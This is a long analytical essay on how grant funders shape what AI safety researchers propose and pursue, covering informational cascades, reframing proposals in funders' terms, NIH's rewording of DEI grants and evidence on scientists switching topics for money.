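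*Why Yes Men* points out that bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear, even though a boss in the position Prendergast describes ought to hide hers until the employee has reported. One explanation in the post is that these bosses have bosses of their own, who think less of a manager whose subordinates disagree with her. A grantmaker who needs a colleague or donor to approve each grant could be in a similar position.

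Openness can also have a better motive. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (De Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) models a manager who can tell a worker what she knows before the worker starts. This saves the worker from rediscovering it but can weaken the worker's incentive to find out more, so the manager sometimes does better by pretending to know nothing. The worker suspects this and holds back effort even when the manager really does know nothing. If the manager could commit in advance, she would share what she knows more often.

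The worker in that model gains only if the final estimate is close to the truth, and so has no reason to flatter anyone. This makes the parallel with funders loose, but the model still suggests that a detailed call for proposals could be worthwhile even if it causes some conformity, because applicants waste less time on what the funder already knows. It also suggests that people will keep guessing if a funder keeps its preferences to itself. If Ruth thinks the grantmakers have opinions about theory and aren't sharing them, she will go on looking for clues.

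Even applicants who want the same research as the funder may give poor advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows how good several projects are and recommends one to a decision-maker, who can also reject them all. The adviser shares the decision-maker's preferences among the projects but ignores the value of what she could do if she rejected them. When that alternative is moderately attractive, the adviser favours projects that look better, even if another would be better for both of them. Ruth might know that her theorem is better than the tests by the funder's own standards and still propose the tests, because she expects the funder to find them more convincing.

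Guessing at what funders want can also push applicants to appear unconventional. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, argued that a person may disagree with an instruction in order to seem able when only that person knows how accurate their information is. Hits-based funders look for ideas that few people appreciate, so applicants might exaggerate how unorthodox their projects are. This is also tailoring, and it could leave many applicants unconventional in the same way.

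### Copying other people's guesses

Ruth can also watch what other researchers do. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) studied situations in which people choose one after another and see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. An informational cascade occurs when someone does best to copy earlier choices, whatever their own information suggests.

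Suppose the main funder is open to theory, but theorists initially think it is equally likely to be open or closed. They decide one at a time whether to stay in theory or switch to evaluations. Each has heard one private hint about the funder, perhaps a remark at a conference, and hints are right 70 per cent of the time. Anyone who finds the odds even tosses a coin.

| Researcher | Private hint | Chance they give that the funder is open | Decision |
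|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed | 30% | Switch |
| 2 | Closed | 16% | Switch |
| 3 | Open | 43% | Switch |
| 4 | Open | 43% | Switch |
| 5 | Open | 43% | Switch |

The third researcher sees two people leave theory. She has heard that the funder is open to theory, which cancels out the first departure. The second departure is much weaker evidence than a hint would be, because that person might have decided by tossing a coin, but it is enough to make her leave too. The fourth researcher realises that the third would have left whatever she had heard, and so learns nothing from her decision. Everyone from the fourth onwards is therefore in the same position as the third, and a hundred researchers in a row could hear that the funder is open to theory and still leave.

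With hints of this quality, the formulas that Bikhchandani and colleagues derived give a 25 per cent chance that the group settles on the wrong belief. A single researcher with one hint would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so the group does hardly better than one person. If the researchers told each other what they had heard, a large group would almost certainly get the right answer. Cascades also start quickly, and the chance that ten people will avoid one is less than one in a thousand.

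But cascades are fragile, because little information supports them. Suppose the funder publishes a vague statement in favour of theory, which readers consider no more reliable than one private hint. The next researcher to get an encouraging hint would then put the chance that the funder is open to theory at 64 per cent, and keep working on it. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrasted cascades with conformity that depends on punishment, which small shocks tend not to break. If Ruth's colleagues left theory because the funder really rejects it, an encouraging rumour won't bring them back for long.

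Real people also copy less than the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 laboratory experiments. On average, participants went against their own information only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. The third researcher in the table faces odds of about 1.3 to 1, so a typical participant in her place would have kept working on theory. Weizsäcker counted this reliance on one's own information as an error, since it cost the participants money. But it helps the people who come later, because someone who acts on a private hint also reveals it. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment with the same title, objected that his test could find errors where there were none, because it relied on estimates of quantities whose true values were known.

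Funders can fall into cascades as well. Bikhchandani and colleagues gave the example of a referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper. The referee should lean towards rejecting it, and a third referee who knows of two rejections should lean further. A grantmaker who hears that other funders have turned a project down is in much the same position. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* describes this as a winner's curse, because if other funders could have paid for a project, your money makes a difference only when they have all decided against it. The post recommends asking those funders what they know.

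Funders sometimes know a lot about applicants. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes anonymised cases from Linch's work for the Long-Term Future Fund. One academic claimed to have a new line of research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field recognised it as routine. In other cases the fund had credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Caution could also be a mistake: Linch had minor worries about one applicant, then learned that another funder had already funded them, apparently without making the same checks, and none of the worries came true.

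Donors made guesses about the fund, too. Several told one of Linch's colleagues that they had paid for a project because they were confident the fund would have funded it. In several cases, the fund had already rejected the project.

It is hard to tell how closely funders follow one another. In the comments on Linch's post, a colleague wrote that the fund and one Open Philanthropy team had compared notes semi-systematically for about a year. Someone from Manifund had checked with other funders on only two of about 20 grants, mostly out of reluctance to bother them. Another commenter thought funders should keep most subjective judgments to themselves so that others would form their own.

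Even moderate following among funders would matter to Ruth. Suppose every funder after the first hears about an initial refusal and becomes half as likely to say yes. With nine funders, the tests now beat the theorem by 5.40 to 4.03, and it would take 17 funders for the theorem to get ahead. Linch acknowledged that well-coordinated grantmakers are more likely to make the same mistakes, and that independent funders might catch unusual projects that others miss.

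Linch gave the risk of cascades as one reason for not publishing explanations of refusals. Explanations would help applicants stop guessing, but they could also lead other funders to copy the refusals.

### Mistakes that nobody corrects

A false belief about a funder can last even if researchers don't copy each other. Suppose the funder would really fund 30 per cent of proposals like Ruth's theorem. If she knew this, she would propose the theorem, because its expected value is 3.0 and that of the tests is 2.4. But she thinks the figure is 10 per cent, so she proposes the tests. If other theorists make the same calculation, the funder receives no theory proposals. Next year's list of grants then contains no theory, which makes their false belief look correct.

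Theorists who overestimate their chance of funding tend to discover the mistake. If they believed the chance was 30 per cent when it was really 10, they would apply, mostly fail, and eventually notice by comparing refusals. Excessive pessimism isn't corrected this way, because pessimists tend not to apply. Even if everyone guesses honestly, the field will therefore tend to think funders are more closed than they are.

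evhub (2021), a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in *You can talk to EA Funds before applying* that many people whose projects the manager would have liked to fund never applied, because they were too intimidated or didn't realise that the fund might pay for their idea. For example, the manager rarely saw ambitious proposals that needed more money than the fund usually gave, perhaps because potential applicants treated the size of past grants as a limit. In the comments, the manager added that the fund could pay high-school students and people with no degree.

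EA Funds, which ran the fund, told applicants on its website that it sometimes met people who hadn't applied because they expected a refusal. Some of them later applied and got money. Jamie, from its sister fund for building the effective altruism movement, reported in *Ideas EAIF is excited to receive applications for* meeting people with promising projects who hadn't known they could apply.

These accounts are good evidence that the mistake happens, but they don't show how common it is. Fund managers hear only from people who eventually speak up, and EA Funds didn't say how many of the hesitant applicants it turned down. Most of the people in these accounts hadn't applied at all, whereas Ruth applies for something else. A funder would find her case even harder to spot, because it would receive a good proposal and have no reason to ask what she had left out.

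A funder that receives no theory proposals may also wrongly conclude that few good theorists want money, and decide not to hire anyone who can judge a proof. The chance of funding for theory might then fall from 30 per cent to 10, making the false belief about that chance true. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that when the organisation looked into what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised to find so few excellent projects ready to start. There may have been few of them, but a search for projects that are ready to start would also miss a theorem that someone had shelved two years before.

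The wish to fit in could make matters worse. *Dynamics of Group Decision-Making*, a doctoral thesis in economics (Orzach, 2025), explores how people who copy public decisions partly to conform can keep a false belief for a long time, because their decisions reveal too little about what they know. If some researchers move to evaluations because their friends have, an outsider may count each move as further evidence of what funders want.

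Stubborn applicants can break the pattern. If each theorist's true chance of getting a grant is 30 per cent and five apply anyway, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will succeed, and other theorists may notice.

Unusual proposals can also be scarce when nobody is guessing at funders' preferences. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) explores a model in which scientists who take risks fail more often, so fewer of them train the next generation. Successful risky work may also be hard to pass on to students. The field grows more cautious even though no individual scientist has become more cautious.

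### When following the funder improves the research

So far the model has counted conformity as a loss because it measures value by Ruth's opinion, but she may be wrong about her theorem. A grantmaker who has read hundreds of proposals might know that several people have already tried her approach, as with the academic whose new idea turned out to be routine. Kristoffersson suggested in *David Kristoffersson's quick takes* that funders share some of their scores with applicants. He accepted that this could encourage gaming, but thought it would also improve applications if the funder's criteria were good proxies for value.

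The model gives a rough idea of how often the funder must be right to improve Ruth's choice. Suppose the theorem is worthless if the funder's low opinion of it is right, which has probability q, and is otherwise worth 10, as Ruth thinks. Its average value is then 10 × (1 − q), against 6 for the tests. Ruth should prefer the tests if q is above 40 per cent, even if both projects were sure to get money. The funder's opinion could therefore improve her choice even if it were wrong slightly more than half the time.

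But the same incentive would have led Ruth to accept tests worth only slightly more than 2.5. That trade would be an improvement only if the funder were right about 75 per cent of the time. She has just as much reason to switch when the funder's judgment is poor, since she needs the money either way. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* recommends steering projects when a grantmaker has good views about them, but warns that a grantmaker who is wrong will destroy a lot of value. Grantees try to keep their funders happy, so a casual remark may have more influence than the grantmaker intended.

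A whole field has more to lose from following one opinion than a single researcher does. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) argues that if competition for grants makes researchers' views more alike, they become more prone to blind spots that a more varied community would probably correct. Suppose ten researchers each choose a direction independently, with a 30 per cent chance of picking one that will succeed, while the funder's favourite direction has a 70 per cent chance. Each researcher improves their own odds by following the funder, but if all ten do so, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from about 97 per cent to 70 per cent.

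If all ten researchers follow the funder, the expected number working in a successful direction is seven, compared with three if they follow their own judgment. That is a strong argument for conformity when every useful contribution adds to the total. But hits-based giving depends on a few enormous successes. If the field needs only one of the ten to be right, the chance of success is 97 per cent when they work independently and 70 per cent when they all follow the funder. Having five follow the funder and five ignore it keeps most of both benefits, with a 95 per cent chance that at least one is right and an expected five working in a successful direction.

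## Describing the same project in the funder's terms

Ruth could describe her theorem to a friend in two sentences, and in one of them she would admit that she doesn't know yet whether it will apply to language models. When she applies for funding, the funder asks what impact her project will have on the world.

To answer, she has to connect the theorem to something the funder cares about, such as a lower risk of disaster from AI. She works out four steps that would have to happen in order: she proves the theorem, its conditions turn out to fit language models, somebody uses them to build a test, and AI developers act on the results. If she gives these steps chances of 40, 25, 50 and 30 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones succeed, the whole chain has a 1.5 per cent chance.

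Her first draft includes those odds and looks weak. In the second, she replaces each "might" with "will", moves the test to the opening sentence and calls the theorem its foundation. She invents no facts about the work, but a reader can no longer tell whether she gives the chain a 1.5 or a 50 per cent chance.

The first draft might have been good enough. A hits-based funder could easily decide that a 1.5 per cent chance of helping to prevent a disaster justifies a year's salary. But Ruth can't be sure the person reading her application thinks this way, and she suspects that other applicants are writing that their work "will" help.

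### One applicant's experience

Van Nostrand (2023), in *Grant applications and grand narratives*, described this pressure from experience. She had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, SFF and Lightspeed Grants, a programme that Habryka's organisation ran. Lightspeed and the Long-Term Future Fund both asked, "What impact will [your project] have on the world?" SFF asked organisations how they planned to improve humanity's long-term prospects.

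Van Nostrand usually wanted money for narrow projects, such as testing vegans in the effective altruism community for nutritional problems. She thought this was substantially more likely to produce useful results than vaguely specified research on alignment strategy, but next to the question it felt "small and sad". She felt an urge to make things up and claim far more impact, with far more certainty, than she believed. Then she wanted to give up, because lying was bad and her true beliefs seemed unacceptable as an answer.

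The application form nearly changed one of her projects. She was applying to Lightspeed for funding to review the literature on stimulants, and found herself describing how the project could grow, including a procedure that individuals could use to test medication on themselves. She would have been delighted if somebody else had developed the procedure, but she didn't want to do it herself, so she removed it before submitting. She blamed the form's questions about how a project might expand more than its question about impact.

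In another Lightspeed application, she wrote only that her project would improve "EA epistemics", meaning how people in effective altruism form their beliefs. She didn't explain why that would be good, and the application succeeded. She said she felt comfortable leaving this out because she had a pretty good idea of how the judges thought and Lightspeed had promised to ask if it had further questions. Without either, she would have struggled to know how much to explain. She thought funders were probably losing equally good proposals from people who knew the judges less well.

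This is one person's account, and her projects were meant to help people in the field rather than to make AI safer directly. She knew others with similar feelings but did not know how representative she was. Lightspeed had tried to put applicants at ease, but for at least one experienced applicant, a single question outweighed that reassurance. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (2023), the organisers asked for basic information "in a plain way" and expected the form to take one or two hours.

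A commenter replied that changing the question wouldn't solve the problem, because every funder wants a large effect for its money, which gives every applicant a reason to exaggerate. The commenter's remedy was a grantmaker who valued careful estimates and could spot exaggeration. The commenter thought these funds almost certainly had such people, though they would sometimes miss things.

Careful grantmakers can catch some inflated claims, but if they can't tell who is exaggerating, they have to discount everyone's estimates. Suppose most applicants double their real estimates and the grantmaker halves every figure. The exaggerators are then judged on their real estimates, while someone who honestly writes 1.5 per cent gets credit for only 0.75. Questioning applicants individually would help, but it takes time and does nothing for people who were too intimidated to apply.

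The comments also show how easily advice on describing a project can turn into advice to do a different one. The first commenter suggested arguing that the nutrition tests might slightly improve everyone's prospects, because many people who work on humanity's survival belong to a community with a lot of vegans, and poor nutrition would leave them with less energy. Van Nostrand could have used this argument without changing her plans. Another commenter suggested a medical service for the very best researchers in the field, which would support a claim to a larger impact but would be a different project.

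Van Nostrand replied that the tests had had an effect, though mostly in a way she hadn't foreseen. Many prominent people in effective altruism had their nutrition tested, and some changed their supplements, mainly because they had read her post about iron deficiency. She hadn't known that iron would stand out, and even if she had, she would have felt uncomfortable listing her power to motivate other people as a plan. She therefore couldn't have given the most accurate account of her project's impact when she applied.

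### Advice against writing to impress

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth (2021) warned newcomers not to write proposals that merely sound good. He worked on much the same kind of theory as Ruth and had received several grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. He wrote that academics commonly make up claims about how their research will help the world, as his own undergraduate education had explicitly taught him to do, and that nobody hires a statistician to check whether the claims are likely to come true. He expected the fund to look very unkindly on this habit, but stressed that he was speculating and that nobody there had endorsed his advice.

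He proposed instead that researchers choose a strategy before thinking about how to justify it. They should ask what the most important problems in the field are and how they are going to solve them. He argued that defending a strategy after choosing it does not make it any more correct. Habryka, then one of the fund's managers, told him he wished applicants would pretend they were "writing me an email explaining what they plan to do".

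But Wentworth also gave advice that looks a lot like reframing. He told newcomers to learn enough of the field's jargon to explain their ideas in familiar terms, and he told theorists to sketch possible experimental tests. Ruth could follow this advice in good faith and write almost the same paragraph as someone who only wanted to please the funder. The difference would be whether she believed the tests might follow from her theorem and was honest about the odds.

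### The application forms in 2026

Applicants no longer face the three forms that Van Nostrand described. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it passed most of its live applications to Lightcone Commons with the applicants' permission, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026, building on software his team had developed for SFF and Lightspeed.

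*Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists four questions that applicants have to answer, covering what they are working on, what they would do with funding, who is involved, and logistical details. None of the questions mentions impact on the world, which is one of the changes Van Nostrand had asked for. But applicants can add as much as they like, so they still have to guess how much justification the evaluators want. The question about funding also leaves room for the kind of expansion that happened in the stimulant review.

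Habryka (2026) doesn't seem to think that a short form removes the pressure, writing in *Lightcone Commons* that potential grantees are "incentivized to pitch themselves aggressively", which often makes evaluation adversarial. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether applicants should study the projects that effective altruists usually fund, or whether evaluators would see that as gaming the system. It's a fair question, since Wentworth had recommended looking at past grants.

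Under the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, applicants could flag an application for a freedom track or a fairness track, each with its own judges directing $2–4 million. The freedom track's objectives included free speech and privacy, and the fairness track's included resisting monopolies in advanced AI. An applicant studying how AI could concentrate power might fit either track. Judges in every track considered all eligible applications, which made the choice matter less, but applicants still had a reason to use the language of the track they had chosen.

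Other funders have tried to accommodate less polished applications. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, expected many of the fund's best grants to go to projects it would not have known to ask for. ARM Fund, in *Our grantmaking process*, said it was willing to support sufficiently good projects even when the case for impact is "more vague". The EA Infrastructure Fund, in application instructions that Barnes quoted, advised applicants to describe a project's strengths and weaknesses honestly rather than try to "sell" it. Applicants have less need to exaggerate if they believe these statements, but they may ignore them if they suspect that everyone else is still overselling.

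Language models have made persuasive descriptions much easier to write. In the 2023 discussion, a commenter reported using ChatGPT to write mission-statement prose for a website, because this was harder than building the site. Van Nostrand replied that she wanted such tools as far from grantmaking as possible, because she feared they would create the appearance of a well-thought-out plan where none existed.

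Applicants in 2026 very probably use these tools, but no AI safety funder appears to have published figures on how many do. There is better evidence of AI use by the people judging applications. In the comments on Habryka's announcement, someone involved in SFF's process described five to ten uses of AI in that year's round, including suggestions for improving judges' notes. Mowshowitz, one of the judges, welcomed the better tools but wrote that the process was clearly breaking down under more than 200 applications.

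Ruth can now have a model write five versions of her proposal, one for each funder, within minutes. As this becomes common, grantmakers learn less about an applicant from a well-written case for impact. Hurried grantmakers may then rely more on references and reputation, which would favour people they already know.

### Whether the work changes too

If researchers only redescribe their projects, the descriptions should change more than the work itself. *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues, 2023) compared descriptions with the work itself in health research. The European Union (EU) had been pushing its collaborative programmes towards work with more direct benefits for patients and health systems. The study covered 26,510 projects that EU programmes and the US National Institutes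 of Health (NIH) funded in 2008–2014 and 2015–2021.

They used the title and summary of each project to decide whether it was mainly basic biomedical research, treatment, diagnosis, population health, or health policy and management. They classified 100 projects by hand and trained a program on them to sort the rest. The program's classifications matched experts' on 82 per cent of a random sample.

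| Programme | Projects | Who chose the topics | Main pattern in project descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU collaborative health research | 1,008, then 1,216 | Mainly the funder | From a fairly even mix to less than 5% basic research |
| European Research Council, life sciences | 3,704 | Researchers | Over 80% basic in both periods |
| NIH P01 | 8,891 | Researchers | Basic research fell from about 72% to 67% |
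| NIH U01, with several lead researchers | 9,328 | Researchers | A stable mix |
| NIH UM1 | 2,363 | Both | Over 55% treatment research |

By the second period, more than a third of the EU's collaborative projects were about health policy and management, and another 30 per cent were about diagnosis. There was no such change in projects funded by the European Research Council, which supports researchers' own ideas, so it is unlikely that European scientists were all moving away from basic research anyway. An early analysis of 344 projects from the EU's next programme found a further shift towards health policy.

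Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues then classified the papers that came out of the grants. They trained the program on 200 papers, and it reached about 95 per cent accuracy. Papers from the EU's collaborative programmes also moved away from basic research, but less than the project descriptions did. In the second period, basic research was still the largest category among the papers, even though it was the main subject of fewer than one in 20 projects.

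Reframing could produce this pattern. The researchers pointed out that applicants write proposals strategically to fit a funder's priorities. Someone who studies cells might promise a better diagnostic test, then publish mostly on cells. But an honest diagnostic project may also need a lot of basic research, and journals may be more interested in that part. Scientists also write papers and proposals for different readers, which could affect how the program classified them.

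The sorting method may also have exaggerated the gap. Each project got one label, for its dominant kind of research, so a project that moved from 55 per cent basic work to 45 per cent could change labels while most of its papers stayed much the same.

Basic researchers may also publish more, but that can't easily explain why the papers shifted less than the projects. Suppose a basic project produces three times as many papers as any other project. If basic projects fell from 25 to 5 per cent of all projects, basic papers would fall from 50 to about 14 per cent of all papers. The papers' share would drop by about 36 percentage points, compared with 20 for the projects.

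The study is fairly good evidence that a funder can change project descriptions faster than it changes published science. It can't show how much of the difference was reframing, because it compares whole programmes, new calls attracted new teams, and the researchers never saw the same project described in two ways.

### Rewording American grants

That comparison was possible because US policy changed in March 2025, when NIH told its staff to review grants for content about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) before releasing more money. If a project did not support DEI activities but its text contained related language, staff were to ask for a version without that language. This pressure was much more direct than what AI safety applicants usually describe, because NIH had told researchers what it wanted.

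Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, compared the public summaries of continuing projects from one financial year to the next. Of the 5,461 projects whose 2024 summaries contained at least one of 235 terms that NIH later reportedly screened for, 39.7 per cent had none of the terms in their summaries by 2025. A year earlier, only four of 5,242 such summaries had lost them all. The researchers couldn't see who had made the edits.

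NIH also uses these texts to work out how much it spends on different subjects. Among continuing projects in its category for racial and ethnic minority health, 99.4 per cent of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category, compared with 15.7 per cent of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population. The reworded projects kept their funding. NIH's published spending on the category fell from $2.61 billion to $1.94 billion. In the slightly narrower set of grants that Xie and colleagues could follow, the reworded projects accounted for about a fifth of the fall.

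It is much less clear how far the research itself changed. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects in which the new summary no longer named a population that the old one had. In 20 cases the edit had changed only the wording, but in 49 it had changed a stated aim or another part of the study concerning that population, so most of these researchers had, on paper, promised somewhat different work.

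Records of clinical trials, which the NIH review did not govern, changed less. Among active trials whose project summary had dropped a population, 4.5 per cent had stopped early by September 2026, compared with 2.5 per cent of those whose summary was unchanged. That difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers had removed the population from the entry criteria of 7 out of 45 trials in the first group and 5 out of 105 in the second. This difference is larger, but the numbers are small, and 18 months is a short time to see a study change direction.

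The evidence from economists is more mixed. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) searched 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026 for words flagged by US agencies, where these appeared in discussions of gender, race or the environment. After lists of the flagged words became public in early 2025, the share of papers using them this way fell by about 2.7 percentage points more at universities that depended heavily on federal research money than at other US universities. The fall was not confined to papers that acknowledged federal funding.

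About half of this fall came from papers whose main question was about gender, race or the environment, so economists may have been changing their topics as well as their words, but the estimates for the two halves were too imprecise to settle this. An economist who kept a question about gender but removed every flagged word would also have disappeared from the count, so Rohner and colleagues had a language model identify papers about gender or race without seeing the list of flagged words. Adding these papers barely changed the estimated fall for gender and race, which was 1.7 points instead of 1.8. This suggests that some topics did change, although chance could explain either figure.

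An older case dates from 2003, when members of the US Congress challenged NIH grants for research on sexual behaviour. Xie and colleagues cite a later survey by Joanna Kempner in which about half of the affected researchers reported removing "red flag" words from titles and summaries, often on the advice of NIH staff, and 17 per cent reported dropping studies. The sociologist Grit Laudel also heard about changed projects when she interviewed physicists about their funding.

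### Translation, misinformation and commitment

A new description is often harmless and may help. If a grantmaker doesn't know what a self-modifying agent is, Ruth should explain it in terms of AI systems that can change their own training. A grantmaker who later learned everything Ruth knew would have no reason to reconsider the grant. Writing out the steps from theorem to benefit might also reveal a weak step. The commenter who defended careful graders made a similar point, that an honest estimate could win the grant or convince the applicant to work on something else.

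Reframing misleads a funder when the description hides something that would have affected the decision, such as Ruth's 1.5 per cent estimate. It can also mislead the funder about the field, even if every grant was a good one. Suppose a funder lists 60 projects as evaluations and 10 as theory, but 20 of the evaluations are really theory projects like Ruth's. The funder will think it supports 10 theory projects when it supports 30. It might conclude that few theorists are left, or that plenty of people work on evaluations, and either conclusion would affect its next call for proposals. Comparing applications with the papers that follow could expose the mistake, though a theorist's papers may take years to appear.

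NIH's published totals, for example, showed a steep fall in minority health funding but didn't show that part of the fall came from edited summaries. AI safety has no comparable system of official categories, but if theorists describe their work as evaluations, the next theorist who reads a funder's list of grants will see even less theory on it.

A description can also commit a researcher to work they didn't mean to do. If Van Nostrand had left the self-testing procedure in her application, Lightspeed could reasonably have expected her to produce it. At NIH, the new wording became part of the agreement. A federal court struck down the agency's instructions in June 2025, but NIH later described renegotiated titles and summaries as terms of the award. Xie and colleagues checked 200 projects whose summaries had dropped the name of a population, and only three had restored it by the end of September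 2026.

An AI safety funder can hold Ruth to her description without enforcing it so formally. When she asks for a second year of money, the grantmaker will want to know what happened to the tests in the opening sentence of her first application. She can explain that they were always a distant possibility, which would make that application look misleading, or she can start building them.

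## Changing the project to one that can be funded

If Ruth does start building the tests, she has moved from reframing to project substitution. Nobody has measured how often AI safety researchers do this. The evidence from other sciences is better, but it is mixed on how easily money can move a scientist to a new subject.

### Scientists who depend on grants

For *The art of getting funded* (2006), Laudel interviewed experimental physicists at German and Australian universities, where shrinking budgets had left researchers increasingly dependent on outside money. The physicists developed strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research. Adapting the research affected its content, including its quality and how innovative it was. Strategies differed between the countries because funding conditions did, and top scientists behaved differently from the rest.

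Laudel thought her findings would apply to other expensive fields that had moved from steady budgets to external grants. Ruth's theorem costs less to work on than the physicists' research did, since it needs no laboratory. But she may be under more pressure than they were, because a physics professor who loses a grant usually still has a salary and she would not.

*Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel, 2023) sorts what researchers do about funding into four groups. Each group includes something Ruth could do.

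| Response | What Ruth might do |
|---|---|
| Changing the resource environment | Persuade a donor to start a fund for theory |
| Acquiring resources | Apply to more funders, or present the theorem as groundwork for tests |
| Using resources | Build the tests quickly and spend the remaining months on the theorem |
| Adapting the content of research | Shelve the theorem and build the tests |

Only the last row describes project substitution, but Laudel argued that all four kinds of response affect the research itself. For example, if Ruth works on the theorem in the months left over from the tests, it will take longer and she may settle for a weaker result.

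A Danish study is closer to AI safety in that the money came from private funders with their own interests. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* compares two groups of biomedical researchers at the same public university. One group worked in specialised centres sponsored by private funds, and the other in a conventional department that had lost out as funding changed. Money was becoming concentrated on fewer specialties, and the scientists felt considerable pressure to adapt their research. This is evidence of how researchers saw their situation, but showing how many changed their research would take a record of their projects before and after.

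Having more sources of money doesn't necessarily reduce the pressure on researchers to change their projects. *The impact of changing funding and authority relationships on scientific innovations* follows three new lines of research, in physics, biology and education, across Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Sweden. More bodies had gained a say over research goals, but the interests behind the funding did not always become more diverse. Research goals were especially likely to narrow where project grants became more important while the state cut its regular support for universities and public institutes. Independent AI safety researchers have never had that regular support, so they start from the position in which goals were most likely to narrow in the four countries.

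### The price of a new topic

Changing subjects has drawbacks for a scientist even if the new subject is better funded, because skills, equipment and half-finished ideas don't all carry over. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to make up for this. He used data from NIH, which sometimes issues calls for research on a topic it has chosen, much like the RFPs of AI safety funders. He measured how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier work, then examined how this similarity and the amount of money on offer affected the chance that the scientist would apply.

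Both made a difference, but similarity mattered far more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to the call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The calls therefore drew heavily on a small group of people whose work was already close to what NIH wanted. Myers found the same pattern with more elaborate models that accounted for differences between scientists and for how they consider competitors.

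In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation took four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year. He described the change as qualitatively small. ACSH, an American science advocacy group, gave the example of a researcher who has to switch from testing one vaccine to testing a vaccine for a different virus, using the same animal and approach. The published abstract has no dollar figure, but Myers still concluded that even a small change of direction requires a substantial amount of money.

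If these estimates applied directly to AI safety, researchers would rarely switch projects to get funding. Switching from proofs to software tests is a much bigger change than switching from one virus to another, and few AI safety grants to individuals approach $1 million a year.

But most of the scientists Myers studied could turn down a call and seek money for their own topic elsewhere. Suppose Ruth needs $100,000 a year. If someone will pay her that for the theorem, another funder would have to offer far more to get her to work on the tests instead. If nobody will, $100,000 for the tests may be enough, because otherwise she would have to leave the field. A researcher two years out of university also has less invested in one subject than someone who runs a laboratory. The NIH figures probably fit established AI safety researchers with several possible funders better than they fit people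 like Ruth.

They also suggest that many of the applicants to a call for proposals like Open Philanthropy's in 21 research areas would already work near one of those areas, and that theorists would mostly not apply. The funder would end up with more work on evaluations because of who applied, even if hardly anyone had given up theoretical work to get the money.

That can be a good outcome for the funder. In the working paper, Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be quite similar. The published version is more favourable to directed research because more productive scientists seemed to pursue the targeted grants, which may have outweighed the extra cost.

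### What scientists would do with unconditional money

Researchers can also look for substitution by asking scientists what they would work on if nobody could influence their choice. Fast Grants, a programme that funded COVID-19 research, asked a similar question. The economist Tyler Cowen, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set it up in April 2020. It raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants that year, and its application form was meant to take less than half an hour.

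In the online magazine Future (2021), the founders reported on a survey of their grantees. Of the scientists surveyed, 78 per cent said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. In that case, 81 per cent said their programmes would become more ambitious, 62 per cent said they would work outside their usual field, and 44 per cent said they would pursue more hypotheses that other people considered unlikely. The founders concluded that scientists themselves did not want to do such conservative research.

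The survey is weaker evidence than the 78 per cent figure suggests, though the same result among AI safety researchers would be alarming. *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021), a news story from *Nature*, reports that only 81 people answered the question. All of them had won money from a programme that set out to be less bureaucratic than NIH. They were answering the people who had funded them, so they might have tailored their answers to the funder, as scientists sometimes do with proposals.

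The question also covers changes other than switching projects. The *Nature* story describes the imagined funding as permanent as well as unconstrained, and a scientist with permanent money might take more risks because failure would no longer end the laboratory. Someone could also answer "a lot" because they would buy better equipment for the same experiments. The 62 per cent who would leave their usual field are the closest thing to a measure of substitution, but they might have added a side project and kept everything else.

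Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, surveyed a much broader group, professors in all the major fields at American research universities. They offered each professor an imaginary grant for any research project, with a randomly chosen amount and duration. The professors then picked from five ways the grant would change their work: riskier projects, greater speed, projects further from their current research, larger versions of existing projects, or greater accuracy.

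The terms of the grant made little difference. Making it 15 to 30 per cent larger or longer changed the chance that a professor would choose a given option by only one or two percentage points. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Larger grants pushed professors towards expanding their existing work, while those who got smaller ones were more likely to explore something new. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design affects who applies more than what the winners do.

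This result is compatible with the Fast Grants result, though the two seem opposed, because the surveys varied different things. Myers and Tham put no conditions on the topic of any grant they offered, so their experiment can't show what such conditions do. Together, the surveys suggest that a grant Ruth could spend on any subject might bring her back to her theorem, but that a longer grant for evaluations would do little, especially as she has no tenure to protect her if the theorem fails.

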